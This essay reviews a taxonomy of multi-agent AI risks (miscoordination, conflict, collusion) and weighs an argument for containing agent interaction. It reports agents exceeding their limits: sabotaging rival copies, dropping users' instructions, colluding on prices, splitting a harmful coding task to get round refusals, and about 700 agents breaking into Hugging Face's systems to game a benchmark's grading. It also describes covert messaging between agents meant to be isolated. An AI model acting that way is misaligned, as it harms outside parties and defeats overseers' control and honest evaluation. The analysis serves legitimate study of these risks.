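# "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" and the case for containing agent interaction

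## The report and its three kinds of failure

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with some autonomy. It places orders, edits files or sends messages, while a simple chatbot only answers questions. Most AI safety research has looked at one system at a time. But widely used agents will interact as buyers and sellers, as cars on the same road or as programmers working on the same code, and they will adapt to one another. Researchers call such a group a multi-agent system, and it can fail in ways that a single agent cannot.

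*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sets out a taxonomy of these dangers. It is Technical Report #1 of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. Researchers at the foundation organized the report after preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led a group of 44 authors from about thirty universities, companies and institutes, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because there are so many authors, being listed as one does not imply agreement with every claim.

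"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" counts a risk only if it is new, much harder to deal with or different in kind once several agents interact. It excludes dangers that a single system would pose in much the same way, as well as the problem of alignment, which is getting one system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The report also says that it "almost entirely neglect[s]" the upsides, among which it lists wider access to AI, help with coordination, and sturdier and more flexible systems. Anyone who wants to derive a policy from it therefore has to supply the benefits. Most of the dynamics it covers had not yet emerged when it appeared, according to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of 19 February 2025.

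Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, and they admit that the border is vague. The principal is the person, group or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. One of their main premises is that having each agent serve its principal faithfully is not enough to make agents safe. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every diner has one, the restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody means to keep, and the diners as a group find it harder to get a table than before, even though each assistant did what its principal would like.

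### Two questions and a payoff table

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" classifies failures by whether we want a group of agents to cooperate and whether their goals are the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate when we want cooperation and the agents have the same goals. If their goals differ but overlap, the failure is conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome that could be better for some agents without being worse for the others. This definition is broader than the everyday one and includes an overfished lake as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation between agents that we want to compete, as in a market. Completely opposed goals leave no room for a failure of cooperation, because every gain for one agent is a loss for another. The report also describes seven risk factors, which are mechanisms such as private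 information or feedback loops that can lead to any of the three failures.

Conflict and collusion are more alike than their names suggest, as a table with invented numbers shows. Two agents, A and B, each choose to hold back or defect. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A defects | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose first that the agents, A and B, run two fishing fleets on one lake. Each can hold back and take a modest catch, or defect and take all its boats can carry. A earns more by defecting whatever B does: 8 rather than 6 if B holds back, and 3 rather than 1 if B defects. The same is true of B. Both therefore defect and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had held back. This counts as conflict under the definition, which covers waste but not unfairness. The lopsided outcomes don't count. Where A has 8 and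 B has 1, every outcome in the table that is better for B is worse for A.

If the same two agents are sellers, holding back means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting. The numbers and incentives are the same, but a payoff of 3 each now comes from the healthy competition that buyers depend on, and 6 each comes from a cartel. The table leaves out the buyers, who pay for the difference.

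The parallel extends to agents that meet repeatedly. Let δ be the probability of another round after each one, and suppose each agent holds back until the other defects, then defects for good. Holding back throughout earns 6/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting at once earns 8 now and 3 in every later round, or 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). For both the fleets and the sellers, holding back earns at least as much as defecting when δ is 0.4 or more. Anything that helps agents remember past dealings, keep promises or foresee retaliation will protect the lake if the agents are fleets and raise the price if they are sellers.

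In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind. They study four arrangements: repeated play, a record of each player's past conduct, a mediator to whom players can hand over their decision, and contracts under which players pay one another according to what they do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone. If some outcome of a finite game is better for every player than an equilibrium of that game, each of the four arrangements can sustain that outcome's payoffs among players who care only about themselves. The theorem concerns only the players' payoffs, so it covers a price war as well as a depleted fishery.

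Whether cooperation is a success or a failure therefore depends on a judgment about what the system is for. That judgment is easy for fuel stations but harder for two delivery firms whose agents divide a city between them. The division may save fuel or may end competition street by street, and measuring the agents' behavior will not settle whether to call it a success or a failure.

Hammond and colleagues expect that miscoordination will tend to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may still cause harm in the near term. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, and more capable agents may make them worse. The most useful test of this prediction so far is *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of experiments that the AI developer Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. Several of the experiments compare older and newer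 Claude models on the same task. The older models are Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; the newer ones include Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues studied miscoordination in their own driving experiment. They further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, each on a different country's traffic rules. One copy learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described simulated scenes in which an emergency vehicle came up from behind on a two-lane road, and each copy chose its move. In 31 of 40 runs, the moves clashed and blocked the vehicle's path. Copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 runs.

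Agents that share a goal and each have sound habits can therefore get in each other's way. The result doesn't show how often this would happen in traffic, because the researchers trained the two copies on conflicting conventions and the copies had no chance to agree on a side. The models tested are also now several generations old.

In one of Anthropic's tests, four copies of a model discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote for one. The facts that all four share favor the worse option, and only one agent knows each of the decisive facts in favor of the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents had a common goal and could talk to each other, but most groups settled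 on what everyone already knew, as human committees also tend to do.

In a second experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together, and all the games were poor. The 80-agent swarms running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms got most of their changes accepted by keeping each agent largely to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 swarms had a high acceptance rate while their agents worked on shared files.

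Both experiments support the prediction that miscoordination fades, though the improvement came late and unevenly. In the voting test it came with one model, and in the coding test two of the newer models improved mainly by avoiding one another. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of how language-model agents over-use a shared resource, also cites work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. Better reasoning may not solve another problem, which is that copies of one model tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and different developers.

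### Conflict

The 2025 report's main experimental evidence on shared resources is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can take a combined 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The researchers also created pasture and polluted-river scenarios with the same arithmetic, and ran 15 models five times in each of the three settings. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most of the others never did.

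This is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. In a game that lasts 12 months, even a selfish agent has reason to leave fish in the lake, and Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. Much of what they measured in 2024 was incompetence, which should decrease as models improve.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight newer models in a modified version of the game, in which each agent needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. When the lake could comfortably feed all five agents, 52.5% of the communities lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, the figure was 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Rehm then let the lake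 shrink until its sustainable yield could feed only four agents. No community survived intact without laws, and 2.5% did with them. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member and then voted them down. Starting with a common fund of 100 units raised the share of intact communities to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared the money out and kept everyone. Scarcity made far more difference than lawmaking in these runs. The rules and the measure of success differ from those of 2024, so the two sets of percentages do not show how much models have improved.

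Recent models defect when the incentive to do so is plain and they won't play again. Tewolde and colleagues tested six of them in four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the fishing table, and all six defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned at length first. An agent told to maximize its own payoff has no better move. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation most effectively, while repeated play worked much less well once partners varied. Anthropic saw a cruder version of the problem when it asked agents to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted 117.

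In Anthropic's most elaborate test of conflict, researchers gave three copies of a model incompatible orders to translate the same server program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, in 120 episodes per model, the researchers observed how the copies responded when their work collided. Copies of every model soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and retaliated by disabling one another's accounts, writing scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and disguising their own code as a rival's.

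The models differed in how the fights ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most episodes one agent locked the others out or the fight never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents agreed to. On that measure the more capable model did better, contrary to the prediction. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that skill in execution and willingness to cooperate are separate traits. Some truces were also odd from the users' point of view. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, which no user had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favor Rust, and the losers then dropped their users' instructions because of the result.

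Together with the one-shot games, this suggests that whether agents can talk and make binding agreements matters at least as much as the model's generation. The prediction that conflict may worsen with capability holds up best where agents can do neither.

### Collusion

The standard case from a real market is German petrol, but the commonly cited figures need correcting. Pricing software became widely available to German filling stations in 2017. Hammond and colleagues (2025) report that adopting it raised margins by 9% in markets with local competition and by 28% in those with two stations. Both figures come from a 2020 working paper. In the published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find that margins rose only at stations with a local competitor, and that in markets of two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted the software.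 Hammond and colleagues omit that condition. In a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the same economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the later estimates at roughly 15% overall and almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had.

The economists inferred adoption, which nobody had observed directly, from abrupt changes in a station's behavior, such as how often it changed prices or how fast it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if two of four markers shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met the test. Where all the stations in a market had adopted, they became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to follow a rise. In terms of the payoff table, matching a cut quickly shortens the time in which a defector earns 8. The pattern fits tacit collusion, though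 Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms, and they cannot tell whether neighboring stations were using the same software. The claim that adoption weakened competition is well supported, but Hammond and colleagues go further by inferring that the algorithms had adapted their strategies in order to collude.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports on a laboratory market in which two sellers, each run by GPT-4, set prices over 300 periods in each of 42 runs. The sellers saw past prices and their own sales but could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to near-monopoly profits and to higher prices than instructions with a reminder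 that a lower price usually sells more. The economists also returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars. That seller then raised its prices, which is good evidence that the sellers kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. The main finding also held with GPT-5.2, a much later model.

In Anthropic's version, between three and eight sellers had identical costs and each sought its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs may also reach the same price by competing, and Anthropic does not report how high the price was. Private channels matter in other settings too. In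 *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel inside teams that were supposed to cooperate. Most of the 19 models they tested colluded to some extent without being prompted, though agents often planned collusion in writing and then did not carry it out.

These studies show that collusion, unlike miscoordination, has not faded, though none shows it growing worse with each generation of models. The study by Fish and colleagues poses the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to prevent collusion by keeping agents apart, because its sellers had no private channel to cut and colluded through public prices alone.

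## How failures start and spread: the risk factors

The risk factors are the mechanisms behind miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and they operate largely regardless of the agents' goals. Private information can make two agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and it can push two rivals into a fight that leaves both worse off than a deal would have. Hammond and colleagues stress that their list of seven factors is incomplete and that the factors overlap. In one of their examples, private information starts a conflict, the agents' reactions to each other make it worse, and a lack of trust keeps them from ending it.

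Four of the seven risk factors have close parallels among people and firms. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant to a deal that the other doesn't, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults. More capable agents won't necessarily solve this, because the better-informed agent often profits from keeping quiet. Selection pressures are the forces in training and the marketplace that determine which agents survive, and developers who reward agents for beating others may end up with deceptive or spiteful ones. Commitment and trust can cause problems in two ways, since agents that can't make believable promises miss useful deals, but an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Multi-agent security covers attacks that need many agents or that spread from one agent to the next.

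Network effects, destabilizing dynamics and emergent agency are properties of whole groups of agents, so they are the risk factors most relevant to deciding how closely to connect agents to one another or to human institutions.

### Network effects

A network consists of nodes, such as people or firms, and the connections between them, such as messages or payments. Hammond and colleagues use "network effect" to mean behavior of the whole network that depends on how its nodes are connected. Someone who tests the nodes one at a time can miss this behavior. Economists usually use the term when a product gains value as more people use it.

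Replacing people with AI agents makes a network larger, because anyone with the software can copy an agent quickly and cheaply. Going from 100 people to 10,000 agents raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to almost 50 million. The network also becomes faster, because agents read and reply in less time than people do, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can interact with many kinds of people and systems.

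Errors spread through these connections. To see how they build up, Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as humorous or for teenagers. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions and GPT-4 marked its answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

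If every rewrite keeps the same fraction r of the answers, then 0.96 × r⁸ = 0.60, which makes r about 0.94. An editor who checked a single rewrite would find that about 94% of the answers had survived, which may be good enough for a light news story. After 20 rewrites at that rate, only about 30% of the questions would still get a correct answer. Better models would slow the loss, but a long enough chain of rewrites would still do the same damage. A model that kept 99% of the answers each time would take 47 rewrites to lose as much as GPT-3.5 did in eight.

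The experiment is better evidence of lost facts than of false ones, because its score counts omissions and false statements alike. A version for teenagers that leaves out a date, for example, makes a question unanswerable without telling the reader anything untrue. The researchers also didn't compare the model with human editors, who lose details too. But the arithmetic applies beyond the experiment, to instructions as well as news. When one agent delegates a task to another, which delegates part of it to a third, small misreadings can add up until the last agent is doing something its principal never wanted.

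Malicious content can spread much faster, because it can include an instruction to pass it on. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a million. Real networks may be less fragile. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson cites new work that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would really spread.

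Agents can also change who deals with whom, which Hammond and colleagues call rewiring. An agent may prefer to deal with other agents because they are always available, answer quickly and cost less, or because it has a bias toward AI. In one harmless case, bots meant to enliven an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members. In commerce, a supplier whose sales agent replies within a second could win an order over a rival whose clerk replies the next morning. If enough buyers use agents, the rival has to adopt one too or lose the trade, and people leave that part of the market without anyone having decided they should. This mechanism is plausible, but a forum anecdote is weak evidence for how large the effect would be.

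The third network problem is that many agents run on a few models. Training a leading model is so expensive that a handful of developers supply most of the agents in use, and those agents may share blind spots. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of invoice. If they err independently, about 10 will misread it, and the number will almost never reach 30. If they all run on one model and always err together, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 either way, but a payment system that can handle 10 misread invoices may fail with 1,000.

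Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since their instructions and histories differ. But Anderson argues that developers underestimate the correlation. Many copies of a model may work in the same company's code or read the same popular website, and anything there that triggers bad behavior in one copy is likely to trigger it in others, even if the copies exchange no messages.

### Destabilizing dynamics

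A feedback loop is the simplest way for agents that react to one another to get out of control. Suppose that whenever a share price falls by 1%, trading programs respond with sales that push it down by a further g%, and that they respond to each new fall in the same proportion. The total fall is 1 + g + g² + ..., or 1/(1 − g) percent, as long as g is below 1. The price falls by 2% if g is 0.5 and by 10% if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it. A loop can also dampen a disturbance, as when traders buy because the price has dropped.

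The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, which Hammond and colleagues attribute to high-frequency trading algorithms, programs that buy and sell far faster than people can. They report that later studies found the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, although they introduce the crash as a feedback loop among trading algorithms. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast programs can amplify a shock, but not that they start one, and it shows how little time people may have to react.

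Agents that learn from one another can also fall into cycles. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players each learn to beat the other's recent moves. One shifts toward paper because the other has been playing rock, the other responds with scissors, and they never stop adjusting, although either would soon settle on a strategy against an opponent with fixed habits. The same thing can happen with Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards. Under modest conditions it leads a single agent to the best course of action, but several agents using it against one another can keep cycling between strategies.

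A cycle is harmless in itself, but it can defeat the purpose of a carefully designed market. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rewards truthful bids, because a bidder who values an item at 10 can do no better than bid 10. Bidding 12 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, in which case she pays more than the item is worth to her. If she bids 7, she may lose an item she could have bought for less than 10. Paes Leme and colleagues (2024), whom Hammond and colleagues cite, show that automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another can still fail to settle on bids that match their true values. A regulator would miss this failure by checking only the auction's rules.

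In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules rather than chance, but tiny differences at the start grow until its behavior can't be predicted, as with the weather a few weeks ahead. In some mathematical models of learning agents, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows. When their report appeared, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behavior in the most advanced AI systems.

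In a phase transition, a gradual change produces a sudden shift, as when cooling water freezes. The price loop above has such a threshold at g = 1, and networks have thresholds too. If connections form at random, the members belong to many small clusters until each has about one connection on average. A few more connections then join a large share of the members into a single cluster. Someone adding connections one by one may therefore see no effect for a long time before seeing a very large one.

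Most of the research on cycles, chaos and sudden shifts concerns simple learning programs in small, abstract games. Language-model agents adapt mostly by reading what has happened so far, and nobody has shown how far the theorems apply to them. The evidence for feedback loops is stronger. In Anthropic's translation experiment, copies of a model took one another's interference for sabotage and responded with worse interference.

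### Emergent agency

A hundred termites can carry about a hundred times as much soil as one. This is accumulation, where the group does more of what each member already does. But a colony can also reliably build a mound, even though a single termite may be unable to build one at all. Hammond and colleagues call this an emergent capability. They distinguish it from an emergent goal, and think it makes sense to say a system has a goal when doing so helps predict what the system will do. Saying "it is trying to build a mound" may predict the colony's movements very well but a single termite's poorly.

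Capabilities and goals can emerge separately. Narrow tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and handling synthesis might together be able to design dangerous chemicals that none could design alone, with the goal coming entirely from a human user. Conversely, a social network's moderation bots might together steer users' politics in one direction, even though each bot only filters posts or tries to keep people reading.

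Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of this risk factor speculative, and it is the only one for which they offered no case study. As of February 2025, they knew of termite-inspired robots that built structures without central direction, but they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no example in any kind of system that posed an obvious risk.

### The incidents of 2026

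Anderson argues that recent events confirm the warning. The earliest of the three he discusses is the weakest evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used several Claude agents to run an espionage campaign. People chose the aim and organized the work, so the case has no bearing on goals that arise within a group of agents.

In the next incident, which was small, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unapproved action on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across runs through public code repositories.

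The third incident was far larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity benchmark and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Three researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, despite this intention, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the benchmark graded their answers so that they could cheat.

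Some of this was accumulation, since the agents pooled notes and computing power, and a group that searches in 700 places at once will find more than one agent does. Anthropic's swarms found about as many software flaws as single agents that processed the same amount of text, which is a reason for caution here. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group also reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In their best example, some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after they themselves had stopped, often at some risk to their own results. An agent shuts down once it has submitted its answer and can never see how the grading works, so no agent working alone could have used that information. This fits the definition of an emergent capability, and it plainly posed a risk.

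The evidence for an emergent goal is weaker. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grading program or information about it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. So nearly all had their own reason to take part. One prominent agent handed out around a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but a goal that a leader passes down already belongs to one member, so it is not a goal that only the group has.

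Still, the agents influenced one another a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of the causes, and describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for what they called the collective. One agent recognized that a step was unauthorized and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Another noted that the intrusion was out of bounds but continued, partly because its "peers" were doing the same. Others refused to take part, and some got in each other's way. OpenAI concludes that the swarm was not a perfectly coherent intelligence.

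Anderson expects such groups to become more ambitious than their members, because an agent with a large aim needs more help and so has more reason to recruit. He admits that this incident gives mixed support, since the group never moved on from cheating on a test. The incident shows a collective capability and goals that spread from agent to agent, but not a goal that belonged to the group alone.

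Network effects explain at least as much of the incident as emergent agency does. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Many copies of the same models had got stuck in the same kind of way and looked for the same workaround. Once they could communicate, they could all use what any one of them discovered. On 11 July, during the peak of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, most of them quickly. That looks like a phase transition, though nobody has tested whether it was one.

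One reason for caution is that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and the model behind those tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that took part in the incident. Another is that OpenAI had run the test without the monitoring and other protections it uses for its public products. When it later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The July incident is therefore evidence of what capable agents can do together when safeguards are weak, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary agents would do it.

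The European Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One request concerns the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the other concerns a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such testing. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The requests dealt with issues such as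 security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. These issues would matter just as much if each company had only one agent.

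## From the risks to an argument for containment

Containment means deliberately limiting the links through which agents affect one another or human institutions, such as banks, courts and public services. Hammond and colleagues do not propose separating agents from the human economy. They use the phrase "containment and isolation strategies" once, in a passage on security, suggesting that restrictive communication protocols could support such strategies in safety-critical fields. But several of their other claims can be combined into a broader argument for containment. This argument needs five premises, which they never assemble, so it is a reconstruction that they might well reject.

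### The five premises

The first premise is that testing agents one at a time does not reveal failures that arise from their interaction. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Jones and others paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The strong model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, and the weaker one did the harmful parts. On the task of writing vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and one such pair succeeded 43% of the time, so testing either model alone would have missed most of the danger.

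This supports testing agents in groups, as Anthropic has since done, more directly than it supports keeping them apart. But rival developers may not want to share systems that they consider commercially sensitive, and no laboratory can assemble every agent that a product will later encounter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, contrasts a company that runs every agent in a system with one whose agents interact with strangers' agents on the open internet. As agents cross organizational boundaries, the company loses the ability to apply the controls itself, and they come to depend on shared rules and public infrastructure. The premise is therefore strongest for open settings.

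The argument also assumes that many human institutions work only because people are few and slow. Hammond and colleagues make almost the same claim, and one of their examples is the assistant that books every restaurant in town. Diners could always have reserved six tables and cancelled five, but few bother because calling each restaurant is tedious. Restaurants came to rely on that tedium without planning to. They could replace it with another deterrent, such as a $10 charge for each booking that is taken off the bill.

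Hammond and colleagues warn that AI assistants could switch their users between financial products so readily that a bank's deposits leave all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds 10 in cash and 95 in loans. A rival offers a slightly better rate, and assistants move 40 within an hour. The bank pays the first 10 from its cash and has to sell loans immediately to raise the other 30. Buyers who know this may pay only 80% of what the loans are worth. At that price, the bank has to sell loans worth 37.5, which leaves it with 57.5 in loans against 60 in deposits, so it can no longer repay everyone. If the same 40 had left over 20 months, loan repayments of 2 a month would have covered the withdrawals.

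The example exaggerates the danger, because real banks can often borrow from a central bank in an emergency. It also leaves out that under the old arrangement, customers who never move their money protect the bank but earn less interest than they could. The premise is sound for institutions like these two, but nobody knows how many others depend on human slowness, and Hammond and colleagues recommend finding out in advance.

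The third premise is that failures can cross from agent markets into human institutions before people can respond. The flash crash of 2010 shows that automated trading can move faster than its overseers can react, and a military case from 2003 shows that some time to react may not be enough. An automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, and they chose to trust it. Neither case involved modern agents. OpenAI's agents did get from a test into another company's systems in July 2026, but they did so by breaking in, not by trading. The premise is plausible for a bank that transfers money instantly, but weaker for a court, which takes weeks to schedule a hearing and would probably notice a flood of automated filings long before ruling on them.

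The fourth premise is that companies won't limit their own agents' connections, because each gains by connecting. If they did limit them, even fast-moving failures would not call for a public policy of containment. Suppose a firm earns 3 by connecting its agents, and that doing so creates risks costing 5, spread evenly over 100 firms. The firm bears only 0.05 of that cost, so it connects. If all 100 firms connect, each earns 3 and bears 5. Hammond and colleagues expect private actors to do too little about problems of this kind unless they agree on common rules. Developers will build communication protocols, which make agents more useful and bring in revenue, but they may neglect tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

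Companies do close some connections, however. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), current laws and terms of service give online platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents. A shopping site that depends on advertising revenue has good reason to block them, since agents don't look at advertisements. The premise should therefore be that companies will close the links that cost them money, which are not necessarily the ones that endanger everyone else.

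### The weak premise

The last premise is that limiting links between agents is feasible and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Hammond and colleagues give this premise the least support. They think restrictions on some multi-agent systems could be useful, but write that it "remains to be seen" what these should entail and where they are feasible. One obstacle is that anyone can run open-source agents, and developers cannot easily control them after release. Another is that the people, data and computers behind a multi-agent system may be spread across many countries with different laws, and international oversight of AI has been slow to develop.

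Even simple rules can be hard to get right. Exchanges set a tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. Hammond and colleagues cite the same 2022 study in one place to say that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion, and in another to say that a smaller one may discourage it. It is also not always clear which link between agents to cut. A regulator would have had to hide the public prices to stop the language-model sellers in the study by Fish and colleagues from colluding, but buyers need those prices too.

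Closing one link may also lead agents to use a worse one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) consider strictly limiting agents' access to payment systems, which could stop a rogue agent from building up wealth. They warn that overly strict limits may drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and nobody has to show identification. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" with 43 others.

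Weighing the losses containment prevents against the benefits it gives up is harder still. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious failure without containment, q the chance with it, L the loss from such a failure and B the yearly benefit that people give up when links close. Containment is worthwhile if (p − q) × L is greater than B. Suppose that L is 100 and B is 2. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% prevents an expected loss of 3 a year, which is enough to justify containment, but cutting it from 3% to 2% prevents only 1, which is not. Hammond and colleagues don't estimate p, q or L, and they leave out B because they set the upsides aside. Their taxonomy can show where to look for losses, but it can't show that preventing them is worth the benefits given up.

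### The case for open connection

Containment would put at risk benefits that may be very large. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Sébastien Krier bases his case on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many disputes privately if bargaining took little time or money. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He too is one of Hammond's co-authors.

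One of his examples is a delivery truck that brings diesel fumes into a residential street. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shortcut saves the delivery firm 4 and the fumes do 0.3 of harm to each of ten households, or 3 in all. If the firm pays each household 0.35, it keeps 0.5 and each household gains 0.05. But if each of the ten negotiations takes time and trouble worth 1, there will be no deal, and the city will probably either ban trucks or ignore the fumes. If agents can negotiate for 0.01 per household, the deal goes ahead. Closing any link between agents could prevent bargains like this, and nobody would notice the loss because the bargains would never have been made.

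Krier thinks easier bargaining would help poor people in particular. Ten thousand residents near a factory rarely organize because it takes so much effort, but their agents could form a coalition at once and name a price for accepting more pollution. He suggests that governments could pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as they pay for public defenders. He also accepts that bargaining can't settle who has which rights to begin with, that courts must enforce the deals, and that the state must forbid some things outright, such as making a pathogen.

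The problems in the taxonomy also apply to this vision. Residents who agree on a single price are doing what a cartel does, and a tool that helps them do it will also help sellers do the same. A reader of Krier's essay raised another difficulty: some effort carries information. A carefully tailored job application used to show that the applicant wanted the job, but AI now makes such applications trivial to produce in bulk.

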